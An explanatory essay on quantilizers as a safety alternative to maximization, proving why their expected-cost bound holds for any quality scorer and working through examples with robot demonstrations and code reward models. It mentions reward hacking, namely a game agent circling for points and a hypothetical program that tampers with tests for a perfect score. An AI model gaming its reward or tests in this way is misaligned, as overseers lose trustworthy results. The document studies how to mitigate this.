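# Why a quantilizer's cost bound does not depend on the accuracy of its quality scorer

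## What a quantilizer does and what its scorer is for

A quantilizer is a system that chooses actions. It ranks the actions that some trusted source (usually a population of people) might take, keeps a fixed share from the top of the ranking, and picks one of them at random. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 as an alternative to maximization, where the system takes the action with the highest score. She was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of forum posts on the subject, dates her first post to 28 September 2015. A paper for a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference followed.

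### The trouble with maximizing a score

Designers can rarely write down everything they want from a system, so they write down a proxy, such as the points in a game or the profit on a trading account. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes an example from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. A reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, played the game with the score as its reward. It learned to drive in a small fixed circle, hitting the same boost over and over, and never completed the race.

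Among people trying to race a boat, a higher score probably goes with a better race. The learner's search went well outside what such people do, to behavior whose score had little to do with racing.

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law now refers more generally to the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once somebody uses it to select or optimize. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, two of which require only a ranking and a cut-off.

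The milder one, which they call regressional, is a matter of luck. Suppose that a score equals true quality plus random noise that averages zero. An action with a very high score is then probably good, and probably lucky as well. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and are independent, half of any lead over the average score is luck: an action that scores 20 points above the mean is, on average, only 10 points better than the mean. The scorer needs no bias for this to happen. The boat is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, where very high scores come from a region in which the usual relation between score and goal has broken down. (Their causal and adversarial variants involve somebody intervening in the system or gaming the measure.)

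A maximizer is badly exposed to all this because it goes wherever the score is highest, however strange the action it finds there.

### The definition

A quantilizer needs three inputs. The base distribution, B, assigns a probability to every available action and is the part the designers trust. It might describe how likely a competent person would be to take each action. The scorer, U, ranks actions by estimated quality and is often a learned model. The kept fraction, p, is greater than 0 and at most 1.

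The procedure sorts the actions from the highest score to the lowest and goes down the list, adding up their base probabilities, until the total reaches p. Everything below that point drops out. The quantilizer then samples from what is left in proportion to base probability. Since the surviving probabilities add up to p and not to 1, each has to grow by a factor of 1/p. The result is the selected distribution, S:

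- S(a) = B(a)/p for an action a that lies wholly above the cut;
- S(a) = 0 for an action below it;
- an action that straddles the cut gets whatever probability remains.

Actions with equal scores can go in any order.

In a small example with p = 0.2, a software team has a slow database query, and B records how often engineers choose each remedy.

| Remedy | Score U | Base probability B | Selected probability S |
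|---|---|---|---|
| Store the results for reuse | 9 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Rewrite the query | 8 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Add an index | 7 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Buy a faster server | 5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Leave it alone | 2 | 0.40 | 0 |

The top two remedies use up 0.10 of the allowance, leaving 0.10. The index has a base probability of 0.20, so only half of that probability survives, and that half becomes 0.50 after rescaling. A maximizer would store the results every time. The quantilizer stores them one time in five and rewrites the query more often, because engineers rewrite queries more often than they store results. Once an action has survived the cut, its score no longer affects its probability.

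This random draw distinguishes a quantilizer from a satisficer, an older design that accepts any action that is good enough. A satisficer has a threshold but no rule for choosing among the acceptable actions. MIRI's *New paper*, the November 2015 announcement of Taylor's paper, raises the worry that one very effective way to clear a threshold is to build a maximizer and have it do the task. Nothing in a satisficer's rule discourages this. A quantilizer will seldom draw this action, because people seldom take it and B therefore gives it a tiny probability. This protection depends on B actually being small for such actions.

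At p = 1 nothing drops out, so S is the same as B. The system then behaves like a randomly chosen demonstrator, which is plain imitation, and the scorer has no effect. As p shrinks toward 0, the selection narrows to the single best-scoring action, which is maximization. Carey adds that this maximization covers only actions in the support of the base distribution, meaning those to which B gives some probability. If no demonstrator would ever drive the boat in circles, the system won't either at any value of p, however many points circling would earn.

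Between the two ends, the scorer is meant to make the system perform better than its teachers. If true quality runs evenly from 0 to 10 across the base distribution and the scorer ranks perfectly, plain imitation gives an average quality of 5. Sampling from the top tenth (p = 0.1) raises the average to 9.5, and sampling from the top hundredth (p = 0.01) raises it to 9.95. Designers accept a smaller p in the hope of such gains; if they wanted only caution, they would set p = 1 and do without the scorer.

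### Filtered imitation

Nobody can write out the probability that a competent person would take each possible action, but a laboratory can collect demonstrations, such as recorded games, robot movements that a person steered by hand, and programs that people wrote. Carey's version of quantilization ranks these demonstrations by their proxy reward and trains a model to imitate only the top fraction. The full set of demonstrations stands in for B, and the trained model stands in for S. Both are approximations, because the set is a finite sample and the model imitates the chosen demonstrations imperfectly.

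Robotics researchers use nearly the same method, though they usually don't call it quantilization. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as a change to behavior cloning, the standard way to train a robot to copy recorded actions. The robot is trained only on the top k percent of demonstrations, ranked by return (the total reward each one earned).

The scorer can itself be a learned model. *D&A* (2026) bases its scoring of robot demonstrations on a vision-language model, which takes in images and text. The robot's fiddly task was to nudge a particular book out of a row, grasp it and lay it on the table. The researchers recorded 50 good demonstrations and 100 poor ones, in which the robot disturbed other books before it finished. They cut the recordings into short chunks, ranked all the chunks together by estimated advantage (roughly, how much a chunk improves on what one would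 expect at that point), and trained a robot on the top 35 percent. In its successful attempts, that robot took 18.8 seconds on average, against 28.5 for one trained on everything. In the notation used here, p is 0.35, although the filter keeps or drops chunks of movement rather than whole demonstrations.

A scorer can also be much cruder. *Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) ranks demonstrations by how smooth the movement is, on the grounds that skilled people move smoothly. On RoboMimic, a set of benchmark tasks for robot manipulation, one of its smoothness measures gave 16% higher success with one-sixth of the data. Smoothness is still only a proxy for doing the task well, because a person can carry a cup smoothly to the wrong shelf.

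Some filters resemble a quantilizer but don't fix p in advance. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) describes a classifier that estimates each demonstration's probability of success and keeps those above a threshold, so the fraction kept depends on how many demonstrations pass.

GreaterWrong's index page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems too pessimistic about the selection step, since roboticists routinely rank their data and discard the lowest-ranked part. But the robotics results above concern quality, measured by success rates and completion times, while Taylor proposed quantilizers to limit harm.

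### Score, true quality and cost

Taylor's motivating example, in MIRI's summary, is a maximizer tasked with making money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. The score can measure the money accurately and still leave out crashes.

A program's score, true quality and cost are three different quantities. Suppose a company wants a small web service where customers can upload photographs, and a learned reward model rates candidate programs from 0 to 10. One candidate has tidy comments and passes the supplied tests, and the model gives it a score, U, of 9.4. An experienced engineer who worked with the program for a month would find it slow and awkward to change, and would rate it 5. That rating is its true quality, V, which is how good the program is by the standard the designers care about. The scorer only estimates V. The program also fails to check the names of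 uploaded files, so an attacker can overwrite any file on the server. The damage from that hole is the program's cost, c, which we can set at 100 units.

The cost of an action is the harm it does. Cost is zero for a harmless program and never negative, so no program can offset the harm of another. The designers may not know what the costs are or which programs carry them. A program's cost also doesn't depend on the scorer. If retraining the reward model moved the rating from 9.4 to 3, the hole in the upload code would be just as dangerous.

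One could count the hole against V instead, and Carey's formal treatment does something similar. It splits the performance the designer cares about into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which the designer left out. In this approach, a harm is a gap between the score and the truth. His February 2019 forum post *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition for why demonstrations help with the implicit part. A teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not often make those same mistakes. For the upload service, it is clearer to track mediocre workmanship and the security hole separately, because a filter can do well on one and badly on the other.

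### A thousand programs

Suppose now that the company has 1,000 programs for the upload service, all by human programmers, and that the base distribution picks each with equal probability, 0.001. Two of them hide a security hole that costs 100 units. The other 998 cost nothing. The expected cost of an action drawn from B is the sum, over all programs, of probability times cost:

2 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.2

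A company that deployed programs drawn at random in this way would cause an average of 0.2 units of harm per deployment, although any single deployment would cause either 0 or 100. The company does not need to know this average or which two programs are harmful. It only needs to accept the average harm that its human programmers cause.

With p = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps the 100 programs that the reward model ranks highest and deploys one of them at random, each with probability 0.01. Taylor's central result, as MIRI reports it, limits a quantilizer's expected cost without any condition on how good the scorer is. If the quantilizer keeps the top tenth, its expected cost is at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and if it keeps the top hundredth, at most 100 times.

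It seems odd that the safety claim should hold even when the scorer is unreliable, since the scorer alone decides which hundred programs are kept. For example, a reward model that has learned to give short code higher scores might rank both dangerous programs near the top, because leaving out a check makes them shorter. They would then displace careful programs that are a few lines longer.

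## Why the 1/p bound holds for every scorer

Suppose the reward model ranks both dangerous programs among the hundred that pass the filter. Each program's probability rises from 0.001 under the base distribution to 0.01 under the quantilizer. The chance of deploying a dangerous program therefore rises from 0.002 to 0.02, and the expected cost rises from 0.2 to 2.0. No other reward model could make this increase larger, because the most harm a scorer can do is let a dangerous program pass the filter, which at p = 0.1 multiplies that program's probability by ten.

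The general proof is three lines long.

### The probability cap

The first line is about probabilities only. For every action a,

S(a) ≤ B(a)/p

An action wholly above the cut is selected with probability exactly B(a)/p, and an action below the cut with probability zero, so both satisfy the cap of B(a)/p. For the action that straddles the cut, let m be the total base probability of everything ranked above it. The straddling action receives the remaining p − m, which becomes (p − m)/p after rescaling. Its full base probability would bring the running total to at least p, so m + B(a) ≥ p. Therefore p − m ≤ B(a), and dividing by p gives (p − m)/p ≤ B(a)/p, which is the cap. Carey states the cap as a lemma and handles the straddling action in the same way.

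An action that straddles the cutoff can have a selected probability well below its cap. In the database example, the index's cap was 1, but its selected probability was 0.50.

### From the cap to the bound

Now bring in the costs. Since c(a) is never negative, multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality:

S(a) × c(a) ≤ B(a) × c(a)/p

Adding this up over all actions gives the expected cost under S on the left, which we can write as E_S[c], and 1/p times the expected cost under B on the right:

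E_S[c] ≤ E_B[c]/p

This is the 1/p bound.

The multiplication step requires costs to be non-negative. Suppose the company let benefits offset harms and gave a cost of −1 to each of 200 programs that repair an old fault elsewhere on the server. The expected cost under B would then be 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the bound would be ten times zero, or zero. But a scorer that kept both dangerous programs and none of the 200 would produce an expected cost of 2.0, which exceeds that bound.

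The scorer affects only one step of the proof, where it determines whether an action lies above the cut, below it or across it. A bad scorer might drop a careful program and keep a dangerous one. The dangerous program then has a probability of 0.01 and the careful one has 0, and neither exceeds the cap of 0.01. The cap holds wherever an action lands, and the two later lines don't involve U, so no step depends on the scorer's accuracy.

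Rényi divergences measure how far one probability distribution lies from another, and one of them is the logarithm of the largest ratio between their probabilities. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) points out that restricting a distribution to a set and rescaling it moves it by a distance that depends only on the set's original probability. At p = 0.1, S is therefore ln 10, or about 2.3, away from B, whether the scorer's top hundred programs are the best in the collection, the worst, or a random hundred.

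Guarantees that depend on a scorer's accuracy are harder to get. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) discusses the usual way of training language models on people's preferences, in which a reward model learns from human comparisons of responses and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. The reward model may predict preferences well on the kinds of response it was trained on, but optimization changes the kinds of response the language model produces, and good predictions on the old ones don't guarantee good behavior on the new ones. For example, repetitive or long-winded answers can earn high ratings that people would not give them. The 1/p bound avoids this problem because it relies on S staying close to B, which the filter ensures by construction, rather than on the ratings being right.

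### For every scorer and every cost

For a fixed base distribution and kept fraction, the inequality holds for every scorer U and every non-negative cost c, even if an adversary chooses the scorer and the cost together.

An attacker with a complete list of the dangerous programs and full control of the reward model could raise the company's expected cost to 2.0 but no higher. This limit holds whether the attacker designs the reward model around a known security hole or finds the hole after the company has trained the model. If we define cost as the scorer's overestimate of an action, changing the scorer changes the cost and therefore the base cost, but the inequality still holds. The bound does require that the attacker cannot change B, p or the random draw. Someone who could control the draw could pick the most dangerous of the hundred surviving programs.

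The same filter also satisfies the bound for many harms at once, such as security holes, leaks of customer data and copyright breaches. Each harm is measured in its own units, and the bound holds for copyright breaches even if nobody at the company thought of them.

The ceiling on the quantilizer's expected cost is a fixed multiple of the programmers' expected cost. If the programmers' expected cost is 0.2, the ceiling is 2.0, and if it is 50, the ceiling is 500.

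### The version for events

Often the concern is whether some bad thing happens at all, and it is awkward to put a number of units on it. Set the cost to 1 for every action that belongs to the bad event and 0 for every other action. Expected cost is then simply the probability of the event, and the bound becomes:

an event with probability r under B has probability at most r/p under S.

For the dangerous programs r is 0.002, so at p = 0.1 the probability of deploying one is at most 0.02, or 1 in 50, compared with 1 in 500 when the company picks programs at random. The event version also shows that the guarantee concerns averages. For a single deployment, the bound limits only the probability of harm.

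The bad event can also depend on chance. Suppose an attacker finds and uses a given hole within a year with probability 0.3. We can set c(a) to 0.3 for the two dangerous programs and 0 for the rest. The yearly probability of a break-in is then 0.0006 under B, so it is at most 0.006 under S.

The limit is informative only when r is smaller than p. If 150 of the thousand programs waste memory, then r = 0.15 and r/p = 1.5, which excludes no outcome. A sufficiently bad scorer could fill all hundred places with wasteful programs. The bound is therefore best suited to harms that are rare among the demonstrators and gives little protection against their common faults.

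The cap limits good events in the same way. If only five of the thousand programs are excellent, a quantilizer at p = 0.1 picks an excellent one at most 5 percent of the time, even with a perfect scorer.

### Three reward models

The ceiling is the same for every scorer, but the company's actual cost varies with the scorer. Three reward models at p = 0.1 illustrate this. Each surviving program has a probability of 0.01, so a surviving dangerous program adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit to the expected cost.

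A model that has learned to recognize missing security checks drops both dangerous programs. Its expected cost is 0, lower than the human programmers' 0.2.

Another model's ratings have nothing to do with security, perhaps because they depend only on the spelling in the comments. Each dangerous program then has one chance in ten of surviving. Averaged over all the rankings such a model might produce, 0.2 of the dangerous programs survive and the expected cost is 0.2, the same as with no filter. About 81 percent of these rankings drop both programs, about 18 percent keep exactly one and about 1 percent keep both, for expected costs of 0, 1.0 and 2.0.

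The model that favors short code ranks both dangerous programs near the top, and the expected cost is 2.0. No scorer can make the expected cost higher, because there are only two dangerous programs and each already has the largest probability the cap allows.

A company with a choice among these models should want the one that recognizes missing checks. The bound is useful when the company can't tell which model it has. Making the quantilizer more selective by lowering p raises the bound, whether or not the scorer is good enough to make that worthwhile.

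### Ties and noisy ratings

A reward model that gives whole-number ratings will produce many ties, and the cutoff can fall within one. Suppose 60 programs score 10 and another 80 score 9. At p = 0.1 the quantilizer keeps the top 100, so the 80 programs that score 9 must share the remaining 40 places.

Carey lets the quantilizer order tied actions arbitrarily, so 40 of the 80 tied programs each get a probability of 0.01 and the rest get nothing. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead divides the remaining probability in proportion to base probability, which gives each of the 80 programs 0.005. If both dangerous programs are among the 80, the expected cost is 1.0 under the proportional rule and 0, 1.0 or 2.0 under the arbitrary rule, depending on the order. Both rules keep each program's probability within the cap, so the ceiling of 2.0 holds under either.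 Discarding all 80 would be unsafe because the other 60 programs would each get a probability of about 0.017, which is over the cap of 0.01.

Learned scorers can also be noisy, so the same program might score 8.1 on one run and 8.6 on the next. Any one set of ratings gives a definite cut, so the probability of selecting a program a is at most B(a)/p. The program's overall probability is the average of these probabilities across all possible sets of ratings, so it can't exceed B(a)/p either. If a reward model flipped a coin and ranked both dangerous programs at the top on heads and at the bottom on tails, the expected cost would be 1.0.

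### The exact worst case

The bound can be higher than the worst possible cost. At p = 0.001, the filter keeps only one of the thousand programs. At worst, that program is one of the dangerous ones and has a cost of 100. The bound is 1,000 × 0.2 = 200, twice as high.

The exact worst case occurs when the scorer ranks actions by how harmful they are, so that U = c. The quantilizer then keeps the highest-cost fraction p of the base distribution, and its expected cost is the average cost within that fraction.

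The 1/p bound itself is enough to prove that no scorer can do more damage. Pick any threshold t. The cost of an action is at most t plus whatever excess it has above t, and that excess, max(0, c − t), is never negative. It therefore counts as a cost in its own right, and we can apply the bound to it:

E_S[c] ≤ t + E_B[max(0, c − t)]/p

This holds for every t, so we can choose the t that minimizes the right-hand side. That t is the cost of the action at the cutoff when we rank actions by cost. The right-hand side then equals the average cost of the costliest fraction p, which is what the malicious scorer achieves.

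People in finance know this average as expected shortfall. A bank calculates it by averaging the losses in, say, the worst 1 percent of outcomes for its investments. According to Herdegen and Munari (2023), in *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall*, it has replaced an older measure, Value at Risk, as the reference measure of market risk in Basel III, the international banking rules. Value at Risk is the smallest loss within the worst fraction, so it doesn't reflect how large the other losses in that fraction are. For the thousand programs at p = 0.1, it would be zero despite the two dangerous programs, because the other 998 do no harm.

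Herdegen and Munari prove that expected shortfall at level p equals the largest expected loss over all distributions that satisfy the probability cap, meaning that their probabilities never exceed 1/p times the original ones. In the discrete case, they also prove this by comparing each outcome with the one at the cut, although they count gains rather than costs. *Maximum Spectral Measures of Risk with given Risk Factor Marginal Distributions* (2020) cites the further result that some distribution reaches this maximum. A quantilizer whose scorer ranks by cost produces such a distribution.

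*Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis* (Rockafellar, 2018) gives the formula with the threshold t and calls the quantity the superquantile. Setting t = 0 gives the simple bound, E_B[c]/p, which is exact when zero is the best choice of t. Zero is best as long as the harmful actions together make up no more than a fraction p of the base distribution, because the action at the cut is then harmless. Once they make up more than that, a higher threshold gives a smaller value. At p = 0.001, the formula gives 200 for t = 0, 50 + 1,000 × 0.002 × 50 = 150 for t = 50, and 100 for t = 100.

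| Kept fraction p | Programs kept | 1/p bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.002 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 200 | 100 |

The exact worst case is never higher than the bound, but the designers need to know much more to calculate it. The company might learn from past incidents that its programmers cause an average of 0.2 units of harm per deployment without knowing how that harm is distributed. It could come from two programs that cause 100 units each, or from 200 programs that cause 1 unit each. At p = 0.1, the exact worst case is 2.0 with the two dangerous programs but only 1.0 with the 200, since none of those causes more than 1 unit. The 1/p bound is 2.0 in both cases. The designers can't guarantee anything lower from the average alone, because the harm might come from the two dangerous programs.

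Expected shortfall also helps when there are several kinds of harm, because the worst case for two harms together is never more than the sum of their separate worst cases. Herdegen and Munari obtain this as a by-product of their proof. Suppose a third program has no security hole but exposes customers' addresses, at a cost of 60. At p = 0.001 the separate worst cases are 100 and 60, but the combined worst case is 100, because the quantilizer deploys only one program and no program has both faults. At p = 0.1 the worst case can include all three programs, so the combined worst case is 2.6, the sum of the separate worst cases of 2.0 and 0.6.

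### Taylor's converse

The probability cap implies the 1/p bound. Taylor also proved the converse, that any policy that satisfies the bound for every non-negative cost must obey the cap.

Let P be the policy's distribution over actions and B the base distribution. Suppose P exceeds the cap for some action a, so that P(a) > B(a)/p. If the cost is 1 for a and 0 for every other action, the expected cost is P(a) under the policy and B(a) under the base distribution. The policy's expected cost is then more than 1/p times the base distribution's, which violates the bound.

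The argument assumes that the bound must hold for every cost function. A policy could exceed the cap on a harmless action without causing harm. But designers who don't know which actions are harmful can't rule out the cost function used in the argument, so they need the cap if they want a guarantee that covers harms they have overlooked. Carey uses a similar construction to find the worst case for any given strategy, assigning the harm to the action whose probability has grown by the largest factor.

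The converse lets us derive the quantilizer from the guarantee. If a policy must keep every possible cost to at most 1/p times its base level, then by the converse, the probability it gives any action a is at most B(a)/p. Among the policies that meet this cap, the one with the highest expected score gives the best-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This is the quantilizer's procedure, and MIRI reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies that are low-cost in this sense.

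"Optimal" here refers to the score U, not to true quality. With a bad scorer, the quantilizer is still optimal for U, but a high U may not be worth having. The calculation is the same one that produced the exact worst case, with U in place of c.

The same bound holds for any policy P that satisfies P(a) ≤ B(a)/p for every action a, whether or not it is a quantilizer. For other selection methods, such as taking the best of N samples or weighting actions by their scores, the bound depends on how large P(a)/B(a) can become.

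### Why a maximizer has no such ceiling

A maximizer puts all of its probability on one action. The ratio for that action is 1/B(a), which depends on how often the demonstrators would have taken it and has no limit set in advance. Among the thousand programs, the ratio is at most 1,000 only because the collection is small and each program has a base probability of 0.001.

Now suppose the base distribution covers every program that a programmer might conceivably write. One of these programs, with a probability of one in a trillion, earns a perfect rating by tampering with the tests and would cost a million units if deployed. It contributes one millionth of a unit to the expected cost of sampling from the base distribution. With p = 0.1, a quantilizer can raise that contribution to at most one hundred-thousandth of a unit, even if the scorer ranks the program first. A maximizer with the same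 scorer would deploy the program every time, at an expected cost of a million units.

If B gives the chosen action zero probability, no multiple of the base cost bounds the action's cost, because the action could be arbitrarily costly without changing the expected cost under B. Carey notes that this affects some methods that look cautious. Many algorithms combine imitation with optimization by adding a reward for resembling the demonstrations to a reward for the score, then choosing the action with the highest total. A robot arm can move to any of infinitely many positions, and a smooth base distribution gives each exact position zero probability. An algorithm that chooses the single position with the highest total therefore has an infinite ratio there, however much weight it gives to imitation. A quantilizer instead draws at random from a region of positions with base probability p.

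## When the cost in question is the scorer's own error

In a forum post that GreaterWrong dates to 9 January 2016, Taylor also applied the 1/p bound to Goodhart's law by treating the scorer's own error as the cost. The tidy upload program has a score of 9.4 and a true quality of 5, so its cost is 4.4 points. If the company retrains the reward model and the program's score drops to 3, the cost drops to zero, even though the program itself hasn't changed.

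The factor 1/p is the same whether the cost is a fixed harm or the scorer's overestimate, and it is independent of the scorer in both cases. What differs is the quantity it multiplies. For a fixed harm, this is the average harm that the human programmers cause, which the scorer can't affect. For the scorer's error, it is the average overestimate on the base distribution:

k = E_B[max(U − V, 0)]

A bad scorer can make k large. The inequality still holds, but it may be too weak to be useful.

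### A lower bound on true quality

An action's true quality is at least its score minus any overestimate:

V(a) ≥ U(a) − max(U(a) − V(a), 0)

Averaging over the selected distribution gives E_S[V] on the left, and E_S[U] minus the average overestimate under S on the right. An overestimate is never negative, so the 1/p bound applies to it, and its average under S is at most k/p. Therefore

E_S[V] ≥ E_S[U] − k/p

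The company can calculate E_S[U] by averaging the ratings of the programs that pass the filter. It then needs only a value for k to get a lower bound on the true quality of what it deploys.

Underestimates don't enter the formula. If the reward model gives a rating of 4 to a program worth 7, and the company deploys it, the company gets 3 points more than it expected from the rating. An underestimate can still do damage by pushing a good program below the cut, but the formula doesn't describe the quality of programs excluded this way. Taylor's post limits the average absolute error, which counts mistakes in both directions. Her guarantee has the same form because an adversary limited to a fixed amount of error would make only overestimates. Designers should separate overestimates from underestimates when they can. If a scorer has an average absolute error of 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from underestimates,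 then k = 0.2, and the penalty at p = 0.1 is 2 points instead of 5.

The formula also depends on the ratings' numerical values, while the quantilizer uses only their order. If a reward model rates every program 3 points too high, then k = 3 and the penalty at p = 0.1 is 30 points. Subtracting 3 from every rating removes the penalty and leaves the selection unchanged, so it makes sense to calibrate the ratings before calculating k.

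### How far to lower p

Suppose k = 0.2 and the mean score rises from 1 under plain imitation to 5 in the top tenth and 6 in the top hundredth.

| Kept fraction p | Mean score E_S[U] | Penalty k/p | Guaranteed true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 20 | −14 |

Going from the top tenth to the top hundredth raises the score by one point and the penalty by 18. Of these three settings, the top tenth has the best guarantee for any k between about 0.011 and 0.44. The top hundredth would be better if the scorer were accurate enough to put k below that range, and imitation would be better if k were above it.

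The worst case of −14 is possible. It requires the reward model to score every program outside the top hundredth correctly and to overrate those inside it by 20 points on average, which is an average overestimate of only 0.2 over the whole base distribution. If true quality can't go below zero, the −14 is uninformative, because the company already knew it would get at least zero. But true quality may well have no such floor if a program can do serious damage.

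A company that watched only the mean score would see 1, 5 and 6 and conclude that each cut had helped. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, makes this objection to quantilization. Raising the acceptable level of risk seems to improve performance until there is a failure, which may be sudden. The survey also questions how anyone could estimate the expected error.

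One answer, from the forum post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, is to set the kept fraction based on the scorer's measured error. The designers hold back some examples from training, measure the scorer's average error on them, and use a concentration inequality (a formula for how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average) to get an upper limit on the true average error. This works if the held-back examples come from the same distribution as the actions the quantilizer will choose among.

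I think the difficulty is the sample size, because the errors that matter most may be rare. Suppose the entire 0.2 comes from 2 percent of programs, each of which the model overrates by 10 points. A random sample of 100 programs has about a 13 percent chance of containing none of these, and the company would then estimate k as zero. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin for this sampling error. If overestimates can't exceed 10 points, then with 100 sampled programs the company has to add about 1.2 to its estimate of k to be 95 percent confident. At p = 0.1 that takes 12 points off the guarantee, which is more than the whole scale. To reduce the loss to 1.2 points, the company would have to assess the true quality of 10,000 programs, which lowers the addition to about 0.12.

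### Other things the designers might know about the error

Designers may know something about the scorer other than its average overestimate. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses the number of states in which the observed reward is false. Take a simplified case with 1,000 states and rewards from 0 to 1, where at most 5 states display the full reward but are worth nothing. If 100 states display the full reward and the agent picks one of them at random, at most 5 of the 100 are false, so its expected true reward is at least 0.95. If only 10 states display the full reward, the lower bound is 0.5. Both bounds equal 1 − k/p with k = 0.005, where p is 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The paper concludes that the strength of such bounds depends heavily on assumptions such as how common high-reward states are.

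Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study language models that generate several responses and use a reward model to choose among them. They measure the reward model's mean squared error, ε², on responses from the base model. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so a small ε says more about the scorer than a small k does. Their analysis limits the average error after selection to roughly ε times the square root of a coverage term, which is the average of the ratio S(a)/B(a) over the selected distribution. For a quantilizer that ratio is never more than 1/p, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

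E_S[V] ≥ E_S[U] − ε/√p

With the same mean scores as before and ε = 0.5, the guarantees are 0.5 for imitation, 3.4 for the top tenth and 1 for the top hundredth. The −14 no longer appears because it came from a case where the scorer overrates a hundredth of the programs by 20 points. That would make ε at least 2, so ε = 0.5 rules it out.

The squared version does worse when errors are rare and very large. If the reward model overrates two of the thousand programs by 100 points each, then k = 0.2 but ε is about 4.5. At p = 0.1, the penalty is 2 using k and about 14 using ε. Both inequalities are valid, so the company can use whichever gives the higher floor.

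A correlation is perhaps easier to come by than either figure. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that score and true quality have a correlation of r on the behavior of the base policy, and derives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the worst case among all true rewards with that correlation. Applied to a single choice by a quantilizer, their result is that true quality exceeds the demonstrators' average by at least

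r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(1/p − 1 − m²)

standard deviations of true quality, where m is the mean score of the kept actions, in standard deviations above the average score.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, m is about 1.75 for the top tenth. A correlation of 0.9 then guarantees an improvement of about half a standard deviation, and the guarantee falls to zero at a correlation of about 0.81. For the top hundredth, even with a correlation of 0.9, the worst case is 1.8 standard deviations below the demonstrators. I find these numbers discouraging, since 0.8 would be a respectable correlation for a learned scorer. But they describe the worst arrangement of errors, and an ordinary scorer may be far from it. Liu and colleagues also note that a correlation gives no protection where the base policy never goes, but a quantilizer never goes there either.

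### When gains offset losses

Carey starts from a weaker assumption and gets weaker guarantees. His implicit reward is the part of true quality that the score leaves out, V − U. He assumes that its average under the base distribution is no lower than some fixed loss, which I'll call h:

E_B[V − U] ≥ −h

This is a net figure, so a program that is better than its score can offset one that is worse, whereas k counts only the programs that are worse. The net figure is easier to obtain because the company could estimate it from the programmers' average rating and average true quality, without knowing which programs the model misjudged.

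The proof of the 1/p bound fails when errors can offset each other, because the probability cap only limits how far a quantilizer can raise an action's probability. The filter can still lower that probability to zero. Under B, a good program that the model underrates may balance a bad one that it overrates. If the filter drops the good program and keeps the bad one, the loss from the bad one grows tenfold at p = 0.1, with nothing to offset it.

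Carey works out what can still be guaranteed when the implicit reward has an upper limit, a lower limit, or neither.

**An upper limit.** Suppose that true quality can exceed the score by at most G points. Then G minus the implicit reward is never negative, so it can serve as a cost, and applying the 1/p bound to it gives

E_S[V] ≥ E_S[U] − (h + (1 − p)G)/p

In the worst case, every action the filter drops is G points better than its score. This adds (1 − p)G of hidden gains under the base distribution, which can conceal an equal amount of extra losses among the kept actions. With h = 0.2, p = 0.1 and a mean score of 5, the guarantee is 3 if G = 0 (Taylor's original case), 2.1 if G = 0.1, and −6 if G = 1.

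Carey also shows that no other strategy has a better guarantee here than a quantilizer with a suitable p. That p may be 1, which is imitation. In the example with G = 1, imitation still guarantees 0.8, compared with −6 for the top tenth.

Adding a constant to make every cost non-negative is a general fix, which *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* also uses, but it can loosen the bound. When the 200 repairs, at −1 each, offset the harm of the two dangerous programs, the average cost is zero. Adding 1 to every program's cost raises the average to 1, so the bound at p = 0.1 is 10, or 9 after subtracting the 1 again. Ignoring the repairs and counting only the harm gives a bound of 2.

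Now suppose that true quality can be any distance above the score but never more than L points below it. Carey finds that the best guarantee then comes from either imitation or choosing the action with the highest score. Every program in the quantilizer's kept fraction could be a full L points worse than its score, because a huge hidden gain on one dropped program can balance the average under B. The quantilizer can therefore lose as many points as the maximizer, and it starts from a lower score.

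Say the highest-scoring program has a score of 7 and L = 5. The maximizer guarantees 2, the top-tenth quantilizer 0 and the imitator 0.8. If L = 10, the figures are −3, −5 and 0.8, so imitation is best. (Carey's theorem is worded as if no strategy could guarantee more than the lower of the imitator's and maximizer's figures. His proof takes a weighted average of the two, which supports only the claim that no strategy can beat the higher one.)

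When the scorer's error has no limit in either direction, only imitating the demonstrators has any guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. Suppose one program in the top tenth carries a loss of a million points and one outside it carries a gain of a million, so that the two cancel exactly under the base distribution. The quantilizer picks the first program one time in a hundred and never picks the second, so it loses 10,000 points on average. Larger losses and gains would increase that average loss without limit.

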